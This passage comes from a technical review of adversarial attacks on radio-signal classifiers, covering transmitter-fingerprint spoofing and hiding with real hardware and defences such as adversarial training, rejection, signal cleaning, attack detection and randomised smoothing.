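
$$Q_{k,m}=10\log_{10}\left|\frac{X_{k,m+1}+(G_k/H_k)D_{k,m+1}}{X_{k,m}+(G_k/H_k)D_{k,m}}\right|^2$$

If one antenna sends both the signal and the perturbation, $G_k$ equals $H_k$ and the channel cancels out of the formula. A design meant to protect the classifier from channel effects would then protect the perturbation from them too. If a second transmitter sends the perturbation, the ratio $G_k/H_k$ remains, and an attacker who can't measure it would need a perturbation that works for many possible values. The second transmitter would also add its own hardware flaws.

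Bit errors may be less of an obstacle here than in the modulation attacks. This classifier uses only the opening chirps, which carry no message, so a sender could perturb only the chirps and leave the rest of the packet unchanged. But the intended receiver still needs the chirps to synchronise, and the attack fails if the eavesdropper takes its fingerprint from another part of the packet. Albousayri and Hamdaoui criticise earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker knows which part the victim uses.

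### Attacks on the IQ samples themselves

Several other digital studies perturbed signals instead of pictures, which makes their power ratios easier to interpret. Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, used outdoor recordings of two LoRa devices, made at five metres and cut into pieces of only 32 IQ samples. FGSM perturbations calculated with full knowledge of a convolutional network made it identify the wrong device for 98.7 per cent of the pieces. The PSR was −3 dB, so the perturbation had half the signal's power. A perturbation calculated for a related network, which distinguished genuine devices from imitations, succeeded on 56 per cent.

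Bao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on DL-Based IoT Device Identification*, attacked a network that told devices apart by their power amplifiers. The attacker had full knowledge, and accuracy fell as the perturbation grew. According to Ma and colleagues, the signals had travelled through a cable. *Hacking the Waveform* used much larger collections, of 500 Wi-Fi devices and 500 aircraft beacons, and its full-knowledge attacks also lowered accuracy.

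Ma and colleagues found weaknesses in other earlier work. One study simulated fading channels, but its classifier was right only 61 per cent of the time before any attack. Another changed a single line of a spectrogram, but the attacker had to repeatedly submit signals to the victim's classifier and read the outputs, which an eavesdropper would not allow.

The best indication of how much signal power a targeted attack needs comes from Albousayri and Hamdaoui, who ran PGD on the IQ samples of twelve Bluetooth devices as a baseline for their own method. They limited the change to each number to 0.05 in one test and 0.25 in another. If their normalised signals had a power of 1, these limits correspond to PSRs of at most −23 and −9 dB. At the lower limit, PGD did only a few percentage points better than guessing, even with full access to the victim's receiver and classifier. At the higher limit,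 with full access, it succeeded about 63 per cent of the time, and the receiver got 14.6 per cent of the bits wrong. Disguising one transmitter as another took a perturbation about as strong as those in the modulation experiments and damaged the message in the same way, though the comparison is rough because the radios and networks differed from those in Liverpool.

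## Copying or hiding a transmitter's fingerprint with real hardware

Most of the attacks in the previous section fed the altered signal directly to the classifier, including the one by Ma and colleagues that misled a network on 81.7 per cent of packets. To disguise itself, a radio has to send the altered signal through its own transmitter, which adds its flaws again. Several teams have tried this with real radios, either to make one transmitter pass for another or to stop an eavesdropper from recognising the transmitter.

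### Three different aims

A sender may want the eavesdropper to mistake it for one specific radio, to mistake it for any other radio, or to match it to no radio at all. Papers often don't make clear which of these goals their success rate measures.

Restuccia and colleagues write the first two aims as separate terms. Let $z_s$ be the signal that reaches the classifier in trial $s$, $f_T$ the classifier's confidence in the target's label, and $f_A$ its confidence in the sender's own label. The sender looks for the change to its signal that maximises

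$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big[f_T(z_s)-\rho f_A(z_s)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is 1 if the classifier already knows the sender and 0 if it does not. The first term rewards resemblance to the target, and the second penalises resemblance to the sender itself. A sender that is content with any wrong label needs only the second term. To be unrecognisable, it would need low confidence in every label, which the formula does not cover.

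Copying a specific radio is the most useful of the three for active deception. An army could leave behind a transmitter that seems to belong to a headquarters that has already moved. Being unrecognisable suits a unit that wants to move without an eavesdropper tracking it. Being mistaken for an arbitrary other radio is less useful for both purposes, because the sender does not choose the false identity and the eavesdropper can keep following the radio under the wrong name if that name stays the same.

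Copying a specific radio is also the hardest, since only one label counts as success. The difficulty of the other two depends on the classifier. Many fingerprinting networks have no label for "unknown", so they always identify an unfamiliar radio as one from their training data, even if it isn't disguised. Hiding from such a network can only mean making its labels unreliable.

### Why a recording is not enough

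The simplest way to copy a fingerprint is to record the target's signal and transmit the recording. In the notation used earlier for fingerprints, and leaving out noise, a genuine signal $x$ from the target reaches the eavesdropper as $\mathcal{R}_V(h*\mathcal{F}_T(x))$, while the replayed copy arrives as

$$\mathcal{R}_V\Big(h_2*\mathcal{F}_A\big(\mathcal{R}_A(h_1*\mathcal{F}_T(x))\big)\Big)$$

The signal still carries the target's flaws $\mathcal{F}_T$, along with those of the imitator's receiver $\mathcal{R}_A$ and transmitter $\mathcal{F}_A$. It has also passed through two channels, $h_1$ to the imitator and $h_2$ to the eavesdropper.

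Restuccia and colleagues measured how much this matters using antennas hung from the ceiling of an office of about 208 square metres, though they do not give the distances between the radios. Five software-defined radios of the same model served as the legitimate transmitters, and five others each tried to imitate one of them. When the imitators sent their own unaltered signals, the network gave them the intended label 20 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five labels. Replaying recordings raised this only to 30 per cent.

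However, the network identified the genuine transmitters correctly only 59 per cent of the time, so it would have labelled even a perfect copy as the transmitter it imitated only about that often.

### Learning from the classifier's answers

The same team then trained a network called FIRNet to reshape the imitator's signal. It passes the signal through a filter that replaces each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and the ones just before it:

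$$\hat{x}[n]=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\phi_m\,x[n-m]$$

The weights $\phi_m$ are complex numbers, so the filter can change the signal's amplitude and phase and strengthen some frequencies over others. Training starts with a filter that leaves the signal almost unchanged. The imitator transmits, gets the classifier's confidence in each label, adjusts the weights to raise the confidence in the target, and transmits again. Each trial signal passes through the imitator's transmitter, the channel and the victim's receiver, so the imitator can train the filter to compensate for all three without measuring any of them separately.

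With a tight limit on the weights, the classifier gave every imitator the same label. Loosening the limit raised the success rate to 79 per cent, and loosening it further, with 20 weights, raised it to 97 per cent.

The classifier identified the imitators as their targets far more reliably than it identified the targets themselves. The filter evidently produced signals that this network strongly associates with each label, which is not the same as reproducing the target's flaws. A second eavesdropper with a different receiver and network might not make the same mistake, but the team did not test this.

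The paper also does not explain how the filter worked. The victim's receiver used the known symbols in each Wi-Fi packet to correct for the channel. If the imitator filtered the whole packet, that correction should have removed most of the filter's effect too. The paper does not report bit errors for the radio test either.

Restuccia and colleagues call the attack black-box because the imitator never sees the network's weights, but the imitator still needs the network's output after every trial. They suggest that a Wi-Fi receiver's acknowledgements could replace that output, but an eavesdropper sends none. In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the imitator gets feedback from an accomplice who has a copy of the victim's classifier and listens from another place. The imitator succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time,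 though only over simulated channels. Against an intelligence service, the accomplice would first have to obtain the classifier.

### Mimicry from recordings alone

In *Improved RF Fingerprint-based Identity Verification* (Reising, Tyler and colleagues, 2024), the imitator had no such feedback, only recordings of the target and of itself. The targets were eight Wi-Fi adapters of the same model, and all the transmitters stood eight feet (2.4 metres) from the receiving antenna. The SNR was 9 dB, at which fingerprinting is already difficult. The imitator used one of two software-defined radios, a USRP B210 (about $4,000) or a HackRF One (about $470).

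The imitator altered only the preamble, the fixed 16-microsecond opening of a Wi-Fi packet. It tried replay and two standard kinds of neural network. One was an autoencoder, which squeezes a signal into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Because this network had learned to rebuild only the target's preambles, its output tends to carry the target's flaws. The other was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a preamble came from the target. The generator $G$ alters the imitator's preambles $x_A$ until the discriminator can no longer tell them from the target's preambles $x_T$:

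$$\min_G\max_D\ \operatorname{mean}\big[\log D(x_T)\big]+\operatorname{mean}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(x_A))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator evaluates the generator's output before transmission. In training, the signal already contains the imitator's flaws when the generator corrects it, but in the attack the transmitter adds them after the correction. The order doesn't matter for a flaw that acts like a simple filter, but it does for others, such as an amplifier that flattens the signal's peaks. A generator can therefore fool its discriminator completely and still produce a poor copy after transmission.

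### Checking a claimed identity

Reising and colleagues also changed the victim's task from classification to verification. Their system checks only whether a signal matches its claimed transmitter, and can reject it. It turns the preamble into a spectrogram, divides this into 212 patches, and calculates three statistics for each patch and for the whole spectrogram. Instead of a neural network, the system uses a support vector machine (an older method that looks for the widest gap between two groups of examples) for each of the eight adapters, trained to separate that adapter from the other seven.

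The main improvement was a matched filter, which compares each of the 13 known symbols in a received Wi-Fi preamble with an ideal copy of that symbol. This averages out much of the noise, and the system calculates its statistics from the result.

Three methods and eight targets gave 24 attempts for each of the two radios. Reising and colleagues count an attempt as rejected if the system accepted at most 10 per cent of its packets. The table compares three versions of the check. The third uses only the patches with the highest entropy, those whose values vary most.

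| Version of the check | B210: attempts not rejected | B210: highest share of packets accepted | HackRF: attempts not rejected | HackRF: highest share of packets accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain preamble | 5 of 24 | about 35% | 1 of 24 | 14.5% |
| With matched filter | 0 of 24 | 10% or less | 3 of 24 | 47.2% |
| Highest-entropy patches | 7 of 24 | 83.4% | 5 of 24 | 32.4% |

With the matched filter, the system rejected 45 of the 48 attempts and accepted at least 90 per cent of the packets from every genuine adapter. The three attempts it did not reject were all HackRF copies of the same adapter. It accepted 22.7 per cent of packets from the replay, 44.4 per cent from the autoencoder and 47.2 per cent from the GAN. Without the filter, the system rejected 42 of the 48 attempts. The paper's conclusion gives 39 of 40, which does not match its results.

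Standard deep learning could therefore copy some radios convincingly without access to the system that checked them. The copies' success depended heavily on what the check measured. A check using the high-entropy patches, which seemed the most informative, accepted a GAN copy of one adapter 83.4 per cent of the time.

The hardware mattered too, but the more expensive radio did not always do better. It did better with the plain preamble and the high-entropy patches, but only the cheaper HackRF got past the matched filter. Reising and colleagues suggest that the filter may have made that one adapter and the HackRF look more alike. The two radios also faced separately trained versions of the check, so part of the difference may not come from the hardware. The team tested only one unit of each model as the imitator.

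A limit of 10 per cent is lenient for a system that guards a network. If each packet independently had a 10 per cent chance of being accepted, an imitator would have a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one of 22 packets accepted. An eavesdropper can tell a copy from a genuine adapter more easily because it can judge many packets together. Even the most successful copy that passed the matched filter had more than half its packets refused, whereas a genuine adapter had at most 6 per cent refused.

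Training the check on signals from a second HackRF stopped all 24 of the first HackRF's attempts on the plain preamble. But the defender would have to know which model of radio the imitator uses, and Reising and colleagues consider this impractical.

### Measuring the flaws and rebuilding them

A replayed recording can only repeat an old message. Albousayri and Hamdaoui instead estimate the target's flaws as numbers and then build a new signal that contains them, with whatever message the imitator wants to send. Their targets were Bluetooth boards of a single model. Bluetooth carries information in the frequency, so an ideal signal has constant amplitude and only its phase $\phi$ changes. With flaws, each sample becomes

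$$I=(1-a)\cos\Big(\phi-\frac{p}{2}\Big)+I_0,\qquad Q=(1+a)\sin\Big(\phi+\frac{p}{2}\Big)+Q_0$$

where $a$ is the mismatch in gain between I and Q, $p$ is the error in the quarter-cycle spacing, and $I_0$ and $Q_0$ are constant offsets. Four more numbers describe the frequency error, the starting phase, and two errors in how the transmitter shapes its changes of frequency.

A neural network estimates all eight numbers from a recording. Nobody knows the true values, so the program trains the network by putting its estimates into the formula and comparing the resulting signal with the recording. The imitator needs neither the victim's classifier nor the victim's receiver.

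When Albousayri and Hamdaoui fed the rebuilt signals directly into a classifier of 12 boards, it gave more than 97 per cent of them the intended label. With 31 boards, the success rate fell to between 40 and 50 per cent, depending on the version of the attack, which is still far above the 3 per cent expected from guessing. They attribute the fall to boards with similar flaws, which also make genuine devices harder to identify. They add that passing for any valid device would be easier than passing for a particular one, but their classifier has no label for unknown devices, so it labels every signal as a valid device.

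They then sent the signals by radio over 1.5 metres, with and without a metal sheet in the way, and over 7 metres in a room with many reflections. The imitator's transmission path added a frequency error of about 870 Hz, which rotates the signal's phase by about 11 degrees over the 220 samples the classifier receives. Correcting for this and for smaller offsets raised the success rate by up to 20 per cent, close to that of direct injection. The success rate still fell at lower SNRs.

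A frequency error depends on the receiver as well as the transmitter, and the paper does not explain how an imitator without the victim's receiver would measure it. The imitator can also correct in advance only for flaws that stay constant. An oscillator's jitter is random and its frequency drifts with temperature, so the imitator cannot know either exactly before it transmits. It also cannot undo the flattening of signal peaks that already drive its amplifier to the limit.

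These results look much better for the imitator than those of Reising and colleagues, but the tasks were different. The Bluetooth classifier had to choose one of its known boards, while the Wi-Fi check could reject a signal. Reising and colleagues also removed the frequency error before taking the fingerprint, whereas the Bluetooth test left it in the signal. That error is one of the easiest flaws to copy because a software-defined radio can set its frequency very precisely.

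### Hiding a transmitter's own fingerprint

A radio can hide its fingerprint without matching another radio's flaws. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Radio Frequency Fingerprints via Active Adversarial Perturbation*, tested this with five software-defined radios that acted as phones on a 4G network. They added the perturbation to the pilots, fixed symbols that the base station uses to estimate the channel. Pilots, like the LoRa chirps, suit fingerprinting because their content is known in advance.

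The transmitters ran an FGSM attack designed with full knowledge of the classifier, which identified unperturbed signals with 99 per cent accuracy. The attack could be restricted to the pilot symbols with the largest gradients, and it still worked when it changed only a tenth of the symbols. Random noise was less effective and less consistent, even when it covered all the symbols and the FGSM perturbation covered only a fifth. The link lost no blocks of data, and the data rate began to fall clearly only at four times the strength of the strongest perturbation in the main test.

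The signals travelled from real transmitters to a real receiver, but the paper does not give the distance. The transmitter also needs an estimate of the channel to the receiver that takes the fingerprint, because it calculates the perturbation for the signal as received and then works backwards to find what to send. A phone can get this estimate from a base station, but not from a silent eavesdropper.

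The experiment counted any wrong label as a success, although the paper's title refers to erasing the fingerprint. If the network had confidently mistaken one phone for the same other phone every time, the attack would have scored 100 per cent, yet an eavesdropper could still have followed that phone. The experiment therefore measured whether a radio can avoid its own label, not whether it becomes unrecognisable.

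In *HidePrint*, the transmitter tries to hide its fingerprint by adding random Gaussian noise to its own signal, which requires no gradient. On data from wired and wireless links, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 was enough to prevent fingerprinting in every case tested, and it lowered the SNR at the receiver by only 0.1 dB. The transmitter can also reveal its fingerprint to chosen receivers while hiding it from the rest.

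If the signal's power is 1, that noise has a PSR somewhere between −34 and −31 dB. Reising and colleagues verified genuine adapters despite channel noise more than a hundred times as strong, and random noise had little effect in the tests by Ma and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues. *HidePrint*'s success therefore probably depends on the type of fingerprint or on very clean reception. A sender could not assume that so little noise would hide its fingerprint from every eavesdropper.

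### An eavesdropper that expects a disguise

The eavesdropper can adapt too. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) studies an eavesdropper that tries to tell whether a signal comes from a trusted member of a network or from an outsider. The sender has the weights of the friendly receiver's classifier and perturbs its signal using that classifier as a surrogate for the eavesdropper's. The friendly receiver removes the perturbation with a neural network trained to do so.

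The signals came from 30 real Wi-Fi transmitters, placed one metre apart in a grid around a receiver. Yuan and Sahay added the perturbations to the recordings, so nobody transmitted a disguised signal. They also simulated the eavesdropper, which they placed right next to the receiver.

An eavesdropper that read IQ samples and did not expect a disguise was right about 88 per cent of the time on clean signals. Its accuracy fell to about 30 per cent under FGSM and 20 per cent under PGD. With only two labels, 20 per cent is much worse than guessing, so an eavesdropper that knew the senders were using PGD could reverse every label and be right about 80 per cent of the time.

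Yuan and Sahay propose giving the eavesdropper's network a spectrogram instead. Under PGD, the network's accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent when its design differed from the friendly receiver's, and at about 60 per cent when they were nearly the same. The perturbations fell mostly at high or low frequencies, while the network relied mainly on the middle ones. The spectrogram's smooth window limits leakage between them. If the perturbation lies at least $\kappa$ standard deviations of the window's frequency response away from the middle band, its leakage into that band is at most proportional to $e^{-\kappa^2/2}$, which is about 1 per cent for $\kappa=3$.

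This protection depends on which frequencies the perturbation happens to occupy. Wen and colleagues showed that an attacker targeting modulation classifiers can keep a perturbation inside a chosen band with little loss of effect, and a sender might similarly confine one to the middle frequencies here. When Yuan and Sahay gave the sender full knowledge of the spectrogram network, the eavesdropper's accuracy again fell to a low level as the perturbation grew stronger.

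They assume that the disguise causes no bit errors, because it changes only the preamble. But the friendly receiver needs the preamble, as it does with LoRa. A Wi-Fi receiver uses it to estimate the channel before decoding the message. In the 4G test by Lu and colleagues, a strong enough perturbation of the pilots, which are also used to estimate the channel, slowed the link.

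## Defences and how well they have been tested

Yuan and Sahay's spectrogram network resisted perturbations calculated for other networks but failed against those calculated for it. Most published tests of defences for modulation classifiers use perturbations calculated for the undefended classifier, so they do not show how well the defended classifier would resist an opponent who knew about the defence.

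The experiments in this section also used only simulated signals. Reising and colleagues, by contrast, used transmissions from real radios to test their matched-filter check for verifying transmitters.

### Why the attack has to change with the defence

A test with a fixed attack can mislead. For example, suppose a classifier gives the right label as long as a score stays above 0, and a clean signal scores 1. The attacker can change one feature of the signal by $u$ and another by $v$, within the power limit $u^2+v^2\le 0.25$, which lowers the score by $4u+3v$.

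The best attack is $u=0.4$ and $v=0.3$. It lowers the score by 2.5, to −1.5, and the label is wrong. Suppose the defender then adds a filter that removes any change to the first feature. The same attack now lowers the score by only 0.9, to 0.1, and the label is right again. If this were the only attack tested, the defence would appear completely successful. But an attacker who knows about the filter can put all the power into the second feature. With $v=0.5$, the score falls by 1.5, to −0.5, and the label is wrong again, with no extra power used.

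Wen and colleagues found that a receiver's filter more than halved the success of ordinary attacks but hardly affected an attack designed to stay inside the signal's band.

It is reasonable to test a defence against an attacker who knows it, even though an interception service keeps its defences secret and does not answer probes. A sender can still build a published defence into its surrogate model and hope that the perturbation transfers to the service's classifier. Hoque and Rahbari, in *Deep Learning Models as Moving Targets to Counter Modulation Classification Attacks*, argue that any fixed defence gives a persistent opponent time to learn it.

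One proposed defence helps a sender hide its modulation from eavesdroppers by repeatedly changing how it disguises the signal. The transmitter and the friendly receiver share a pool of networks and perturbation methods, and switch between them at random times. In simulation, the strongest eavesdropper succeeded no more than about 40 per cent of the time. An eavesdropper could rotate its classifiers in the same way, but this would help only if a perturbation designed for one of them failed against the others.

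### Accuracy on clean signals is a poor guide

A more accurate classifier is not necessarily harder to fool. In 2019, Flowers and colleagues compared networks with different input lengths and found that the one with the longest input was the most accurate on almost clean signals and the least accurate under strong perturbations.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found a similar reversal between types of network. On unperturbed simulated Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals, their convolutional network was right 97 per cent of the time and their three recurrent networks about 91 per cent. Under FGSM perturbations stronger than about −18 dB, the convolutional network became the least accurate of the four.

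### Training on perturbed signals

Adversarial training adds perturbed signals to the training data, together with their correct labels. The network then minimises

$$\beta L(x,y)+(1-\beta)L(x+r,y)$$

where $\beta$ sets the balance between clean signals $x$ and perturbed signals $x+r$.

On an easy task, adversarial training can leave accuracy on clean signals unchanged. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller trained a network to tell apart BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and QAM16 with 99.9 per cent accuracy. FGSM with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 (a PSR of −17 dB if the signals had a power of 1) cut accuracy to 48 per cent. After adversarial training, accuracy was 77 per cent under FGSM and still 99.9 per cent on clean signals.

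The benefit of adversarial training depends on how well the training perturbations match those in the attack. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler trained VT-CNN2 on FGSM perturbations of a single strength. The network improved against attacks of similar strength, but against much weaker ones it could do worse than a network with no defence.

The defence works in two steps. An LSTM network first estimates the strength of the perturbation as either zero or one of three levels, with PSRs of roughly −16, −6 and −2 dB. It then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that level. The estimate was correct 72 per cent of the time and within one level 97 per cent of the time.

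At high SNR, the strongest attack reduced accuracy to about 10 per cent for the undefended network and about 60 per cent for the two-step system. On clean signals at high SNR, the two-step system was about 76 per cent accurate, slightly below the undefended network. The gap was wider at SNRs between −10 and 10 dB.

The test favoured the defender because the attacks used the same method and strengths as the adversarial examples in the training data. When the attacker used DeepFool instead, a system trained on FGSM gained only about 8 per cent in accuracy over the undefended network. Training on DeepFool raised accuracy under DeepFool attacks to 57 per cent at high SNR, but a defender seldom knows which attack to expect.

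Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler describe their attacker as having perfect knowledge of the defender, but it steals the original network, before the retraining. They describe no attack on the retrained classifiers, and none that also misleads the strength estimate so that the signal goes to the wrong classifier.

Owfi and colleagues tried to prepare a network for attacks it had not met. Their eleven surrogate architectures and five attack methods give 55 ways to make a perturbation, of which they used 50 in training. In each round, the program picks one of the 50 and divides the perturbed signals into two sets. It takes a few training steps on the first set, which change the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. It then measures the loss $L_2$ on the second set and adjusts the starting weights:

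$$\theta'=\theta-a\nabla_\theta L_1(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-b\,\nabla_\theta L_2(\theta')$$

Here $L_1$ is the loss on the first set, and $a$ and $b$ are step sizes. The program selects for starting weights that become accurate after a few steps, rather than weights that are already accurate on the current attack. This method, called meta-learning, aims to produce a network that adjusts quickly to a new attack.

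On the perturbed signals from the later dataset, ordinary adversarial training lowered the error rate from 79.6 to 66.0 per cent and meta-learning lowered it to 53.6 per cent. The error rate fell to 39.1 per cent when the network was also adapted to the new dataset with ten labelled signals per modulation and many unlabelled ones. An eavesdropper might have to label such signals by hand, because the radios it monitors do not provide labels.

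The five remaining combinations, which Owfi and colleagues call unseen attacks, use attack methods that the network was trained on, though not with the same surrogate. Each method appears in eleven combinations, so leaving out five cannot remove any method from the training. The attacker also calculated the perturbations on surrogates for the undefended task, never on the defended classifier. Owfi and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean signals, so it is unknown whether the defence lowers it.

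### Refusing to answer

A classifier can also decline to label a signal that looks unlike anything in its training data. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, built such a system on VT-CNN2. They took the output of the network's last layer of features, $f$, and passed it to a support vector machine, which calculates a score for each modulation:

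$$S(f)=\sum_i w_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert f-f_i\rVert^2}+b$$

The $f_i$ are the features of selected training signals, and the $w_i$, $\gamma$ and $b$ are constants. Each term is close to zero unless $f$ lies near $f_i$, so a signal far from all the training examples gets little support for any modulation. The system gives the label with the highest score only if that score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise rejects the signal.

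The last layer is worth examining because the effect of an adversarial perturbation grows as the signal passes through the network. Noise of the same strength changed that layer's output much less than the perturbation did.

The researchers also added noise to the training signals and softened the training labels, so that the network aimed for about 91 per cent confidence in the right modulation instead of 100 per cent. To measure the benefit, they estimated the size of the FGSM step needed to close the gap between the network's two highest scores, dividing the gap by the rate at which the step would shrink it. The average step needed rose from 0.00113 to 0.00167, which means about 3.4 dB more perturbation power.

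They set the threshold so that the system rejected 10 per cent of the clean signals it would otherwise have labelled correctly. An analyst has to deal with each rejected signal. The table gives results at an SNR of 10 dB. Under attack, they counted rejections as successes, so the defended system's figures combine correct labels and rejections.

| Modulation | Undefended, PSR −20 dB | With rejection, PSR −20 dB | Undefended, PSR −10 dB | With rejection, PSR −10 dB |
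|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 64% | 66% | 0% | 7% |
| QPSK | 2% | 31% | 0% | 2% |
| 8PSK | 1% | 54% | 0% | 6% |
| PAM4 | 86% | 83% | 37% | 46% |
| QAM64 | 13% | 59% | 0% | 34% |
| GFSK | 74% | 89% | 1% | 36% |
| CPFSK | 66% | 98% | 2% | 34% |
| AM, single sideband | 16% | 98% | 0% | 59% |
| AM, double sideband | 61% | 86% | 21% | 61% |

Rejection helped greatly against the weaker perturbation, except for BPSK and PAM4. Against the stronger one, the system still accepted a wrong label for more than 90 per cent of BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK signals. These three modulations also preserve messages best under perturbation, which makes them attractive to a sender that wants to hide.

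In this experiment the attacker knew about the defence. The attack followed the gradient of the support vector machine's scores and counted as finished only when the wrong label's score exceeded the threshold. That makes the test more demanding than most, but the attack took only one gradient step. The rejection system would probably do worse against PGD, as other defended classifiers did in the same group's later tests.

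Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues conclude that the defence works on "real radio signals", but their dataset is the one that O'Shea and West generated in GNU Radio.

### Cleaning the signal first

Another approach is to try to remove the perturbation before classification, without changing the classifier. An early version used an autoencoder. When Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tested one with VT-CNN2, it raised accuracy at high SNR to 50 per cent under a perturbation of about −16 dB. Under stronger perturbations, accuracy fell to nearly 10 per cent.

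Liu and colleagues published a more elaborate cleaner in October 2026. Its training mixes a clean signal $x$ with random noise $e$ in varying proportions,

$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,e$$

and teaches a transformer to recover $x$ from the mixture and the value of $t$. At $t=1$ the mixture is the clean signal, and at $t=0$ it is pure noise. The idea is that real signals make up a tiny part of all possible lists of 2,048 numbers, and that the network learns to move any input back to that part.

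The receiver passes the incoming signal to the network unchanged, along with a chosen $t$, and the network processes the signal as a mixture with that $t$. A lower $t$ makes the network remove more, including details that distinguish modulations. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after cleaning, for 24 modulations at an SNR of 10 dB. Assuming a signal power of 1, the two PGD attacks had PSRs of at most −17 and −11 dB.

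| Signals | $t=0.70$ | $t=0.80$ | $t=0.85$ | $t=0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38% | 54% | 70% | 80% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 39% | 45% | 42% | 38% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 37% | 39% | 37% | 34% |
| PGD-type attack with momentum, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 29% | 26% | 23% | 19% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 34% | 50% | 60% | 72% |
| C&W, 9 iterations | 36% | 47% | 61% | 71% |

Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 as a compromise. Lighter cleaning left 80 per cent accuracy on clean signals, so this choice reduced clean-signal accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. Adversarial training on PGD examples reduced it more, to about 64 per cent, and was less accurate than the cleaner under every attack tested. It also took 14.7 hours on a graphics card, compared with 1.2 hours for the cleaner, which needs only clean signals for training.

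The high figures for DeepFool and C&W are weaker evidence for the defence than they appear. Both attacks stop just past the boundary between two labels (DeepFool here went only 0.01 per cent beyond the distance it estimated was needed), so almost any alteration can push the signal back. This would explain why the lightest cleaning worked best against these attacks. An attacker who expected the signal to be cleaned would push it further past the boundary.

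The study describes no attack designed to account for the cleaner, so the table shows only how well the cleaner removes perturbations made without it in mind. An attack that accounts for it would be easy to set up. The cleaner processes each signal in a single pass and has a usable gradient, so an attacker with access to both networks could run PGD on them as a single network.

### Looking for signs of an attack

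An eavesdropper might accept that its classifier is fragile and try to notice when somebody is exploiting this. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller proposed two warning signs. One is the signal's peak-to-average power ratio,

$$\frac{\max_n |x_n|^2}{\operatorname{mean}_n |x_n|^2}$$

which has a typical range for each modulation. A channel that weakens all samples equally leaves this ratio unchanged, so it should survive transmission better than the amplitude itself. The other sign is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is low when the network is confident in one label and high when it spreads its confidence over several. After a one-step attack, the outputs were often spread out.

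Neither the power ratio nor entropy is a reliable sign of an attack on a single signal, so the researchers compared groups of signals. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions and calculates the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same source. With 50 clean and 50 perturbed signals, the power ratio gave probabilities below 0.001 for BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK, but 0.24 for QAM16, which is too high to indicate an attack. With 200 signals in each group, the probability for QAM16 fell to 0.014. Entropy separated the groups far more clearly for all four modulations.

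The small groups also produced false alarms. When Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller compared two groups of 50 clean BPSK signals as a control, the power ratio gave a probability of 0.004. A receiver using the usual limit of 0.05 would have flagged this as an attack. The false alarms disappeared with groups of 200 signals. Groups of that size are easy to collect from a radio that transmits continuously, but not from one that sends only a short burst.

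This detector doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, so its drawback is false alarms. A new channel could cause more of them because it also changes the classifier's outputs, and the researchers don't claim that the entropy test would still work after transmission. They tested both signs only against one-step FGSM. An attacker adapting to the detector could add a penalty for changing the power ratio and keep adjusting the perturbation until the network was confident in the wrong label. Bahramali and colleagues did something similar when they trained their perturbation generator against a detector.

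Dong and colleagues trained a network to check individual signals for attacks. It passed about 97 per cent of clean signals and caught nearly all PGD attacks of medium or high strength, but fewer C&W attacks.

The system then tries to repair the signals it flags. It estimates the Shapley value of each of the 128 sample positions, which is the position's average effect on the score for the correct modulation when it is added to every possible selection of the others. Positions with negative values lower that score on average under attack, so the system deletes the worst of them and retrains the classifier on the shortened signals. Under a repeated version of FGSM, accuracy rose by about 15 per cent at the weakest of four perturbation strengths and by 38 to 51 per cent at the other three.

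To find the harmful positions, the defender needs labelled signals perturbed by the same attack. The main experiment used 330. With only 40, accuracy fell by about 9 per cent under the strongest attack and hardly at all under weaker ones. Dong and colleagues assume that a cooperating transmitter sends these signals first and that the attacker perturbs them like any others. An interception service has no such transmitter. Their paper also does not describe an attack that tries to fool the detector and the classifier together.

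### Several views of one signal

Flowers and colleagues found that shifting a signal in time by half a symbol weakened their attack, so they suggested that a receiver could classify several time-shifted copies of a signal. If the copies received different labels, the receiver could treat the disagreement as a warning. A small frequency shift might also weaken the attack. The method needs no retraining, but they did not test it as a defence.

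An attacker could respond by designing the perturbation for many shifts at once, as Gazit and colleagues did against drone detectors. The classifier might then give all the copies the same wrong label. Such a perturbation would be less effective or need more power, but nobody appears to have measured the difference.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tested an ensemble that averaged the outputs of six networks, three trained on IQ samples and three on the signals' frequency content. Under FGSM at about −16 dB, the ensemble was right nearly 50 per cent of the time at high SNR, while their two-step system exceeded 60 per cent. The ensemble was better at SNRs between −10 and 5 dB. An earlier study of the same design had reported much better results, but with only four modulations instead of eleven. The networks trained on frequency content were also less accurate than those trained on IQ samples at most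 SNRs, so including them reduces accuracy on clean signals.

### What a certificate covers

A certified defence proves that no perturbation below a certain size, however it was crafted, can change the label. Kim and colleagues applied the best-known method, randomised smoothing, to VT-CNN2.

The receiver makes many copies of the incoming signal, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the copies stay where they were and the vote can change only a little. If the winning label would receive at least a share $p>1/2$ of an unlimited number of votes, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each input number, then no change to the signal of total length less than

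$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

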